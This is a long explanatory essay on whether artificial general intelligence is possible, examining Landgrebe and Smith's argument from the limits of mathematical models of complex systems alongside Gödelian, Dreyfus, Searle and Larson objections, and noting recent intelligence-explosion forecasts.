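# Is machine general intelligence impossible? The mathematical, physical and biological arguments, and the case for an intelligence explosion

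## What the impossibility thesis says, and how it would rule out a singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine at least as intelligent as a human being. Researchers have proposed it repeatedly since the late 1940s, often adding that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in a rapid rise known as an intelligence explosion. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the point after which the development of AI would become irreversible and uncontrollable, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in 2005. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, Landgrebe and Smith reject the possibility of both AGI and an intelligence explosion. Their impossibility thesis is that nobody will ever build an AGI, because mathematics rules it out. Without AGI,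 they argue, there can be no singularity.

Many of the people who build AI expect something very different. In September 2026, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others warned in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems might take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. They reported that some experts expect full automation of that research within a few years, but they also called an explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) noted in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. In November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project made a bolder prediction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that 2027 would probably bring an AI so good at AI research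 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) maintained in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, published on 9 October, that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

### The authors and their book

Jobst Landgrebe has degrees in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, Cognotekt, which has sold working systems to insurers and other businesses since 2013. Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, best known for his work on ontology, which in computing means formally classifying what exists so that different databases can share data. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, thought the pairing of an engineer with a philosopher was noteworthy in itself.

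In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith made an earlier version of the argument that dealt only with conversation. They reasoned that an AGI would have to reproduce the way people behave in dialogue, that mathematics cannot model this behaviour, and that AGI is therefore impossible. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, widened the claim from dialogue to the whole human mind. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, adds a chapter on the limits of physics, and extends the case to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

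They concede more than the title suggests. Both are materialists who hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they do not appeal to a soul or any other non-physical ingredient. They also call themselves "fervent optimists" about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks.

### What counts as intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as AGI if either its intelligence equals or exceeds that of human beings, or it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. The second condition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. It reflects their view that AGI research aims to produce something useful.

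They adopt a definition of intelligence from Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century. An organism behaves intelligently when it responds in a meaningful and fitting way to a situation that is typical neither for its species nor for the individual. It must do so suddenly, without trial and error and regardless of any earlier attempts at the problem. Scheler adds that instinct determines the solution. A parrot that finds its way to food past an obstacle unlike any it has met would qualify.

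Landgrebe and Smith distinguish a basic intelligence, which people share with the higher animals, from a further kind that is unique to humans and closely tied to language. They argue that machines can have neither. No one, they write, will engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance even of a crow. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo outplayed the best humans at the board game Go. Landgrebe and Smith call this a stunning achievement, but one confined to a closed setting in which rules determine everything. Scheler's definition concerns the first response to something new, so a high score on a familiar kind of task is little evidence of intelligence.

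### Computers, models and training

The argument depends on a precise definition of what computers can do, and the standard one dates from the 1930s. A Turing machine, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, is an imaginary device with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Under a typical rule, a machine in state 3 that reads a 1 writes a 0, moves one square left and goes to state 7. A function is computable if a machine with some such table produces the correct output for every permitted input in a finite number of steps. Addition is computable, and so is perfect play in chess, though the chess computation would take an enormous amount of time.

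According to the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, a Turing machine can compute anything that an idealised person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. Modern computers are much faster than a person with pencil and paper, but they cannot compute any function that a Turing machine cannot.

A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that stands in for some part of the world. For example, the equation h = h₀ − ½gt² predicts the height of a stone t seconds after it is dropped from height h₀, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and air resistance is ignored. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish this kind of prediction from description. Plain English is enough to describe how a parrot forages, but predicting what the parrot will do next takes a causal model, which has to be mathematical. They also require a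 model to be "synoptic", which means that it covers the whole system, and "adequate", which means that it predicts accurately enough for the task at hand. A model that falls short of this gives only a partial emulation. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, give the example of a weather forecast, which reproduces some of what the weather does, for a while.

Their view of computers builds on this. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement models. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing, even on faster chips, will reproduce what the system does.

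Neural networks might look like a way out, since nobody writes their equations by hand. To see why Landgrebe and Smith think otherwise, it helps to know how training works. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome; for a fair die, each face gets one sixth. A language model computes a much larger distribution. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The network that does this is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers start from more or less random values and run the network on examples. For each example xᵢ they compare the output f(xᵢ) with the right answer yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ turns the mismatch into a number. The average over n examples is the empirical risk:

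R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Calculus then shows which small change to each parameter would lower this average. The training program makes those changes, measures again, and repeats this many times. The goal is a low error on cases outside the training examples. The usual mathematical guarantee that a low empirical risk carries over to new cases holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

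A trained network is therefore still a mathematical model and a Turing-computable function. The model is implicit, in that an optimisation procedure found its parameters and no person could read the equations and say what each part is for. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that if some systems cannot be modelled mathematically, training will not produce a model of them either.

### Three senses of "impossible"

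Much depends on how strong a word "impossible" is, and Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical, physical and mathematical impossibility.

Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes. Such verdicts can go out of date. In December 2022, a laser experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California released more fusion energy than the lasers delivered to the target, though far less than the facility drew from the grid.

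Physical impossibility is a conflict with the laws of physics. As an example, Landgrebe and Smith cite the scallop theorem, which the physicist Edward Purcell presented in 1977. In a very viscous fluid, a swimmer that merely opens and closes like a scallop makes no net progress, because each closing stroke undoes the opening one. Landgrebe and Smith state the result for every kind of swimmer, but Purcell's theorem covers only strokes that look the same when run backwards, so bacteria can swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail.

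Mathematical impossibility means that a precisely stated problem has no solution, regardless of the data, hardware or ingenuity available. The classic case is the halting problem, which asks for a program H that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If H existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, and no program can do what H is supposed to do.

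Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine, although that is strictly a physical impossibility, and they consider the objection that new mathematics might one day make AGI possible. Smith replied in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that this would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." In the October paper, Landgrebe and Smith go further and doubt that the human mind can create such mathematics at all. Their claim that AGI will never be possible therefore depends partly on a judgement about what mathematicians will be able to discover, whereas the halting problem will stay unsolvable whatever anyone discovers.

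### The argument, step by step

Landgrebe and Smith number the steps of their argument. Slightly reworded, they are:

- **A1.** An AGI requires technology whose intelligence is at least comparable to that of humans.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and the rest of the nervous system) in software.
- **B1.** To emulate a system's behaviour in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts this behaviour.
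- **B2.** Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- **B4.** Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- **C.** Therefore AGI is impossible.
- **D1.** A singularity would require an AI capable of engineering a machine more intelligent than itself.
- **D2.** At least at first, that AI would need people's help in reaching a series of highly complex goals, and so would have to communicate with them persuasively.
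- **D3.** Only an AGI could reach such goals.
- **D4.** Therefore a singularity would require an AGI.
- **E.** Therefore a singularity is impossible.

"Complex system" is used here in a technical sense, for systems with properties such as changing parts, an outside supply of energy, dependence on context and chaos. The opposite is a "logic system", such as a clock or a computer, whose behaviour can be described by explicit equations or rules. Even an extremely complicated machine can be a logic system.

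These twelve steps do not involve consciousness or the will. Landgrebe and Smith do deny that machines could ever have either, because they think mathematics cannot model them. But a reader who disagrees, or who thinks the question has no clear answer, can still follow the argument from A1 to E.

Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept C and E. Several of the premises are fairly uncontroversial. A1 only spells out the definition of AGI, D1 describes what a singularity would involve, and B3 is hard to deny once "complex system" has the meaning just given. Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on A2, B1, B2 and D3.

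B2 is the mathematical core of the argument, and the central part of the book defends it. B1 determines how strong B2 must be. If a useful emulation must closely predict everything the brain does, B2 needs to rule out only very good models, but if a rough model would do, it must rule out rough ones too. A2 rules out routes to AGI that don't emulate the brain. Without it, even if B1 to B4 were all true, someone might build a machine that copes with the human world by means quite unlike the brain's, and that machine would meet the second half of the definition of AGI. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject such alternatives elsewhere in the book.

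D3 matters only for the singularity. Even if C is true and AGI is impossible, a set of narrower systems, each good at some part of AI research, might still improve its successors quickly, and E would then fail. D2 and D3 are meant to rule this out. D2 relies on language, the subject of the 2019 paper. The AI would have to persuade people, and Landgrebe and Smith do not believe that a machine can converse as humans do.

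## Earlier arguments that machines cannot think, and how the new one differs

When Landgrebe and Smith present their argument, even friendly audiences mostly answer that sceptics have made such claims before and that progress has refuted them. Philosophers since the mid-twentieth century, and at least one eminent mathematical physicist, have argued that no machine could think. Most experts reject at least the best-known of these arguments, so it matters whether the impossibility thesis is new or restates an old one.

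*Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) offers a standard for judging all these arguments. Rapaport, a computer scientist whom Landgrebe and Smith thank in their book, treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. Because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is beyond computers, as Turing proved the halting problem to be. Rapaport finds that no such argument against AI has won general acceptance. The most determined attempt starts from a theorem in logic.

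### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements, so precise that a computer could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic is incomplete, which means that it leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns a claim about what a system F can prove into a claim about whole numbers. This allowed him to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. The rest of the reasoning is short:

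1. Suppose F proves G. Then some number encodes that proof, and F can verify this by calculation, so F also proves that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so F is inconsistent.
2. Hence, if F is consistent, F does not prove G.
3. G is true exactly when F does not prove it. Hence, if F is consistent, G is true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that this refuted mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons that a machine has finitely many types of operation and built-in assumptions. Anyone with enough paper and patience could write these down as rules and axioms, and the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true would be the theorems of some formal system F. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce G, but a human being who follows the three steps sees that G is true. So the human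 can do something that the machine cannot, and the same argument applies to any other machine a mechanist proposes. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, explains that Gödel's theorem gave him something more than the halting problem, which might seem a more natural tool because it concerns Turing machines directly.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help the mechanist, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own. Installing a routine that adds Gödel sentences endlessly does not help either, because some finite rule must generate them, and the system that includes this rule still has a further Gödel sentence it cannot prove.

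Turing had considered an argument of this kind in the late 1940s, and he replied to it in print in 1950. He wrote that a person who catches out one machine has scored a "petty triumph" but cannot triumph over all machines at once, and that people give wrong answers too. Lucas responds that he is asking whether a mind is a machine, not which is superior. In his view, the mechanist has to name a particular machine that can do everything a mind can, so a single failure, however trivial, shows that this machine isn't the mind.

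The trouble lies elsewhere. Steps 1 to 3 do not establish G. They establish that G is true if F is consistent, and F can carry out the same reasoning. In symbols, with Con(F) for the statement that F is consistent and ⊢ for "proves":

F ⊢ Con(F) → G

If F could also prove Con(F), it could prove G in one more step. By step 2 a consistent F never proves G, so it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The human therefore does better than the machine only by knowing that F is consistent. For Lucas's argument to work against every machine, people would have to be able to tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent, which is highly implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* traces this objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a "wide consensus" that Gödelian arguments against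 mechanism fail.

People do have good grounds for believing that small, familiar systems are consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of standard arithmetic using a principle of induction that goes beyond it. But a machine with Gentzen's principle among its axioms can give the same proof. So machines, like human mathematicians, need not be confined to standard arithmetic.

Lucas anticipated the objection that human minds may be inconsistent. He admits that people contradict themselves, but says their inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", and that they withdraw one side of a contradiction once they notice it. A truly inconsistent system would assert anything, since in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. He also thinks a mind can reasonably affirm its own consistency on informal grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's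 *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports the rejoinders that some logics block the inference from a contradiction to everything else, and that a contradiction may be buried so deep that nobody ever draws anything from it. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, a natural way of thinking about collections that turned out to be inconsistent. Someone who resolves to remove contradictions as they come up still does not know that there are none.

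In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded, more modestly, that a person may be a Turing machine but unable to find out which one. The machine's program might be so complicated that nobody could construct its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help construct it. They could, but they would still need to know that the system is consistent, which is harder than constructing the sentence.

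C. H. Whiteley had already made the point more neatly in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. That other people have this advantage over Lucas does not show that he is a machine.

Gödel was more careful than his followers. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that no one can ever solve. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) separates this weaker "either/or" claim from the stronger claim that minds do surpass machines. Gödel also believed the stronger claim, but on the philosophical ground that human reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could never answer.

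### Penrose's two arguments

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A system is sound if it proves only truths, and Penrose argues that no system people could know to be sound captures everything human mathematicians can establish. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but points out that human reasoning might still come from a sound system that people cannot recognise as sound.

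Penrose tries to close the gap by treating F as a list of axioms and rules of inference. He argues that people would see that each axiom is true and would hardly rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious, so they would see that F is sound. Chalmers objects that F might instead be, for example, a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can turn any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program.

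Putnam (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the mind*, is blunter and calls the book's appearance "a sad episode in our current intellectual life". He imagines the program being as long as the New York telephone book, so that somebody could write it down but nobody could understand it well enough to judge whether it outputs only correct proofs. Penrose had discussed programs simple enough to understand and programs too long to write out, but missed the ones in between.

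A better argument, which many reviewers overlooked, comes late in the same chapter. In Chalmers's simplified version, we assume that a mathematician knows her reasoning powers are exactly those of a formal system F. She also knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. F′, which is F plus the true statement "I am F", must then be sound too, so she can see that its Gödel sentence is true. But now that she knows she is F, her powers are just those of F′, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that a formal system captured her reasoning.

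Chalmers found no knockdown refutation at first, and then located the fault in the mathematician's certainty that she is sound. Let B(A) mean that a reasoner believes A. Suppose that the reasoner can do arithmetic, can apply elementary logic to its own beliefs, and is aware of what it believes. Gödel's method yields a sentence S that is equivalent to ¬B(S), "the reasoner does not believe S". Then:

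1. If the reasoner believed S, it would believe ¬B(S), which is equivalent to S. Being aware of its own beliefs, it would also believe B(S), and so it would believe a contradiction.
2. The reasoner can work this out. If it is certain that it never believes a contradiction, it concludes ¬B(S).
3. But ¬B(S) is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S and has landed in the contradiction.

None of these steps depends on the reasoner being a computer. A human who was unassailably certain of her own consistency would run into the same contradiction, so Penrose cannot attribute it to computation. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

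Later logicians have found further problems with the notion of truth that Penrose needs. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, notes that the argument seems to require a notion of truth that applies without restriction, even to sentences about truth, and that such a notion makes its premises inconsistent. Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a system with suitably unrestricted notions of truth and provability and proves Gödel's "either/or" in it.

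Mathematicians also make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map, and it stood until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this far too vague. Putnam adds that a program simulating mathematicians would also have to be able to retract earlier conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs of that kind. Lucas had maintained that the theorem would still apply to a self-correcting machine, but Putnam is right, because the statements such a program finally settles on may not be listable by any formal system.

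Penrose also argues that something in the brain must follow physical laws that no computer can properly simulate. He thinks this is likely only in "the no-man's-land between quantum and classical physics", where present theory has a gap, and he looks for it in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The neuroscientist Stanley Klein doubted that such quantum effects could survive in tissue as warm and floppy as the brain's. There is little reason to expect them without the Gödelian argument.

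Even if the Gödelian argument were sound, it would matter little in practice. Lucas calls the question that the machine cannot answer "niggling", and he allows that engineers may one day reproduce any particular mind-like behaviour. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026 without having to establish their own consistency. A machine with this one limitation could still cope with the human world as well as people do, which is all that Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI requires.

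### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Hubert Dreyfus based his attack on AI more on how ordinary people drive, chat and recognise faces than on what an ideal mathematician can prove. He was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s, when its AI laboratory was making large promises. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would have proved an important new theorem. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972. He was criticising symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit symbols and write rules for manipulating them.

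Dreyfus identified four assumptions behind this optimism and argued that researchers treated these hypotheses as axioms. One, the biological assumption, is that the brain works with something like on/off switches. Neurons do fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but Dreyfus cited research suggesting that their timing varies continuously. Few AI researchers still defended this assumption by the early 1970s, so the other three mattered more.

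The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whatever the brain's hardware is like. Dreyfus replied that people do sometimes follow explicit rules, but always against a background of habits and expectations that they have never put into words. A researcher could give up the psychological assumption and still hold the epistemological one, as John McCarthy, another founder of the field, did. This is the view that a programmer can always express people's knowledge formally, however they store it. The most basic assumption is the ontological one, that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent.

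A programmer might define a chair, for example, as a seat with legs and a back. But people also know what chairs are for, and Dreyfus pointed out that this knowledge depends on having bodies whose knees bend in a certain direction and on customs such as eating at tables. Each of these facts leads to others, with no natural end. Even with a very long list of facts, a program could not find the few that matter at a given moment unless it already had some sense of what is relevant. More rules for judging relevance would raise the same problem.

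Skill is hard to reduce to rules for a related reason. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and usually couldn't state a rule for it. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that experts no longer follow the learner's rules and simply see what the situation calls for. If so, interviewing experts and encoding their answers, as the builders of "expert systems" were then doing, doesn't capture their skill.

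AI researchers mocked Dreyfus at the time and were delighted when he lost a chess game to a program, although he had never claimed that computers would always play badly. His main argument held up well, since the predictions for 1967 failed and rule-based systems never acquired common sense. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over".

But the field had turned to neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody has to write down what a face looks like or when a remark would be rude. This supports Dreyfus's account of skill but undermines much of his case for pessimism, because a network still runs on an ordinary digital computer. The computer follows explicit rules for adding and multiplying numbers but needs none about faces. By the early 1990s Dreyfus had changed his argument. He now held that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their sense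 of what matters, and that this would require something like a human body and human needs. His claim was now about what training can achieve, which engineers can test, rather than about what computers are.

Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, but they do not rely on his reasons, which came from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. They say their case rests on the mathematics of complex systems and therefore covers neural networks and any other software people may invent. They regard the old debate between rules and networks as naive, because mathematicians have known since the 1950s that Turing machines can compute both. If premise B2 is true, the switch from symbolic AI to neural networks does not weaken their argument the way it weakened Dreyfus's.

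### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was willing to grant that a machine could perform as well as a person. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rule book tells him, purely by the shapes of the characters, which other characters to pass back. These answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the form of symbols and not with what they mean.

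Searle had tried the argument out on audiences around the United States and printed their replies. Some gave the systems reply, that the man is only part of the system and the whole room, with its rule book and baskets, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does, which defenders of the systems reply deny. They can say without contradiction that the memorised program gives rise to a second, Chinese-speaking mind that the man knows nothing about, though many people find this absurd.

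Others proposed connecting the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols would have some link to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the camera's output is just more symbols. Another group suggested a program that simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. In response, Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes laid out like that brain, and argued that nothing in this system understands Chinese. Still others asked how anybody knows that other people understand, if not from their behaviour. Searle thought this missed the point, since he was asking what understanding is, not how to detect it.

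He liked to add that nobody gets wet from a computer simulation of a storm. Rapaport counters that a computer that composes in the style of Bach is actually writing music, not just simulating the process. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like composing.

The Chinese room argument is about understanding, not performance. Searle describes the room as answering as well as a native speaker, so a machine like it might pass every test, do every job and design its own successor. He also thought that some machines can think. He regarded brains as biological machines and held that an artificial device with the same causal powers would think too.

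Landgrebe and Smith support their denial that machines could be conscious with an argument from Searle's later work, *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Searle argued that computation depends on observers, as money does. Without people, a dollar bill would be only a piece of paper, and a computer only a set of physical processes.

### Larson and the missing kind of inference

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, returned to the question of what machines can do in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The myth is that human-level AI is inevitable. Larson builds his case on three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished in the nineteenth century. Deduction works out what must be true if the premises are true, and symbolic AI automated it. Induction generalises from many cases, which is what Larson thinks machine learning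 does. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and proposes a hypothesis that would explain it.

Larson holds that a mixture of intuition and guessing is at the core of human intelligence, and that no one knows how to program it. Suppose, for example, that someone comes home to a wet kitchen floor and guesses that a pipe has burst, since that would explain the water. The guess isn't a valid deduction, because a spilled bucket would also wet the floor. It isn't a generalisation from past cases either, since the person may never have had a burst pipe. The possible explanations are endless, but people usually think of a few sensible ones without going through the rest.

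Larson doesn't claim that no one ever will, and on the first page he calls the future of AI "a scientific unknown". Landgrebe and Smith admire the book but think this concedes too much, and they disagree with Larson about why abduction is missing. Larson complains that nobody works on it because the myth has taken hold. Landgrebe and Smith find that hard to believe of a field they call "unrestrainedly opportunistic", and they suspect that researchers have tried and failed. Researchers had tried, since programs for abductive reasoning in logic go back decades. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machine learning performs induction, because they think the people who designed the training procedure did the inductive thinking.

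Of these arguments, Larson's is the most vulnerable to progress in AI. It describes a gap in the methods of its day, and a system that regularly forms good hypotheses about unfamiliar situations would close that gap, whatever its internal process is called.

### How the impossibility thesis compares

Penrose sorted opinions about machines and awareness into four positions, labelled A to D. A is that thinking is just running the right computation. B, which he attributes to Searle, is that a computer can simulate whatever the brain does, but the simulation isn't aware of anything. C, his own position, is that a computer cannot even simulate the brain properly. D is that no science can explain awareness. Chalmers objects that the scheme mixes up three questions: what it takes to simulate a brain's physical action, to produce awareness, and to explain awareness. Only the question about simulation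 bears directly on whether AGI is possible.

Landgrebe and Smith are closest to C. A reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* found their view of the brain reminiscent of both Dreyfus and Penrose. But Penrose has to postulate physical processes that no computer could simulate, while Landgrebe and Smith assume that the brain obeys the known laws of physics and argue that people cannot use those laws to work out what such a complex system will do.

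The table compares the six positions. It leaves out James Lighthill's 1973 complaint about the number of combinations a program must search, because that concerns the amount of computing needed. It also leaves out Toby Walsh and François Chollet, because their doubts are about the intelligence explosion.

| | What they deny | On what ground | Is the mind wholly physical? | Does it cover all future machines? | What would refute it |
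|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | That any machine is a complete model of the mind | Gödel's theorem | He rejects any purely mechanical explanation | All that work by definite rules, with or without random choices | A gap in the proof, which logicians have found |
| Penrose | That a computer can simulate human mathematical insight | Gödel's theorem, plus a conjecture about physics | Yes, but through physics not yet known | All computers, though perhaps not devices that use the new physics | A gap in the proof, or evidence that the brain's physics is computable |
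| Dreyfus | That explicit rules can capture skill and common sense | The role of body, habit and situation in human thought | Yes; he does not appeal to a soul | Mainly symbolic AI; a weaker case against networks | A rule-based program with common sense |
| Searle | That running a program is enough for understanding | The Chinese room | Yes, as a product of the brain's biology | All that merely run programs | An argument that the right program does suffice; no performance would |
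| Larson | That known methods lead to human-level AI | The lack of abduction | The argument does not depend on it | No | A machine that reliably forms good hypotheses |
| Landgrebe and Smith | That anyone can build an AGI | The limits of mathematical models of complex systems | Yes | Yes | A machine that copes with the human world as well as people do |

The claim in the last row is the boldest, and unlike Searle's, it could be disproved by a machine's performance. It owes more to the older arguments than its mathematics suggests. Like Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, though they rely on different phenomenologists. They take their definition of intelligence from Scheler, and their accounts of the will, intention and value from Scheler, Adolf Reinach and Nicolai Hartmann. They also cite *One Boy's Day* (1951), in which the psychologist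 Roger Barker and a colleague recorded everything that a seven-year-old called Raymond did in a small Kansas town on 26 April 1949. The record fills more than 400 pages, and every act in it belongs to a particular setting. A machine that emulated Raymond's mind would have to deal with all those settings and any new ones. This is very close to Dreyfus's point about the background of human thought. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could write the background down as rules, whereas Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody could model it or collect representative data on it.

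By Rapaport's standard, Landgrebe and Smith offer the right kind of argument, but not quite what he asks for. A proof that cognition is not computable would show that no program for it exists. Premise B2 states only that people cannot build the model from which they would write the program, so a program might still exist. In a review of the book, the AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) calls it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI, but makes a similar point by recalling McCarthy's remark that people can build systems they cannot understand.

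## Why complex systems are said to defeat mathematical modelling

Premise B2 is that nobody can build a predictive mathematical model of a complex system, and premise B3 is that the nervous system, including the brain, is a complex system. How strong a claim B2 is depends on how good the model has to be.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes the book's full definition of an adequate model. A model is adequate for a list of requirements if engineers can use it to build an artefact or an emulation that satisfies the whole list. It may be almost exact, with errors too small for any experiment to detect, or approximate, as long as the errors don't matter for the purpose. A synoptic model is one that engineers could use to build or emulate the system or one of its components. By this standard, a tide table is adequate for a harbour master but not for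 someone who wants to know where the next wave will break.

### Logic systems

In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) give logic systems three features. First, these systems have a fixed phase space, or set of possible states, with one dimension for every variable that describes the system (a pendulum has two, its angle and its speed). Second, they are ergodic in carrying out their main function. Third, they behave in much the same way wherever they are. For example, the solar system would keep its orbits if it were a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri, and a car works on any suitable terrain. Landgrebe and Smith class neural networks as logic systems too, even GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters.

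For Landgrebe and Smith, whether something is a logic system or a complex system depends on which aspect of it they are considering. They count a steam engine as a logic system when they consider how its pistons drive a locomotive, and as a complex system when they consider how its boiler loses heat. They admit that phones and laptops also dissipate energy, but say that this rarely matters to what the devices are for. Elsewhere they describe a nuclear reactor as a logic system that becomes complex when it gets out of control. This is a sensible way to talk about machines, but if a laptop's heat is irrelevant to its main function, some of the brain's complexity may be irrelevant to intelligence.

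### The seven properties

The book lists seven properties of complex systems, and organisms are supposed to have all of them.

The parts of a complex system appear and disappear over time, and so do the variables that describe them. A child who learns to swim, for example, can move in ways that no variable in an earlier description of the child represented. Equations relate a fixed set of variables, so a model made before such a change may be unable to represent the new behaviour.

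In a complex system, the way elements interact depends on which elements are involved. In Newton's account of the planets, masses, positions and velocities fully determine the motion. Inside a cell, an enzyme called a kinase takes a phosphate group from the energy-carrying molecule ATP and attaches it to a protein, which often switches the protein on or off. The three molecules play different roles, and in complex systems such roles can change over time.

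"Force overlay" means that several of the four fundamental forces of physics act together. In the Sun, gravity squeezes the gas, the strong and weak nuclear forces take part in fusion, and electromagnetism carries energy outwards as light. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the book's claim that no exact mathematical model of such an overlay is possible. Yet astrophysicists' models of the Sun predict the speed of sound through most of its interior to within about one per cent. The overlay should matter even less in a brain, where the nuclear forces hold atomic nuclei together but otherwise have almost no effect on the chemistry.

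Non-ergodicity means, roughly, that the average over one long run can differ from the average over all possible runs. Children in a school playground fall into patterns, but the patterns can change at any moment and for many reasons, so Landgrebe and Smith think we could never find a law by watching the children.

A driven system has an outside supply of energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Sunlight drives the weather, and without it the winds would die down.

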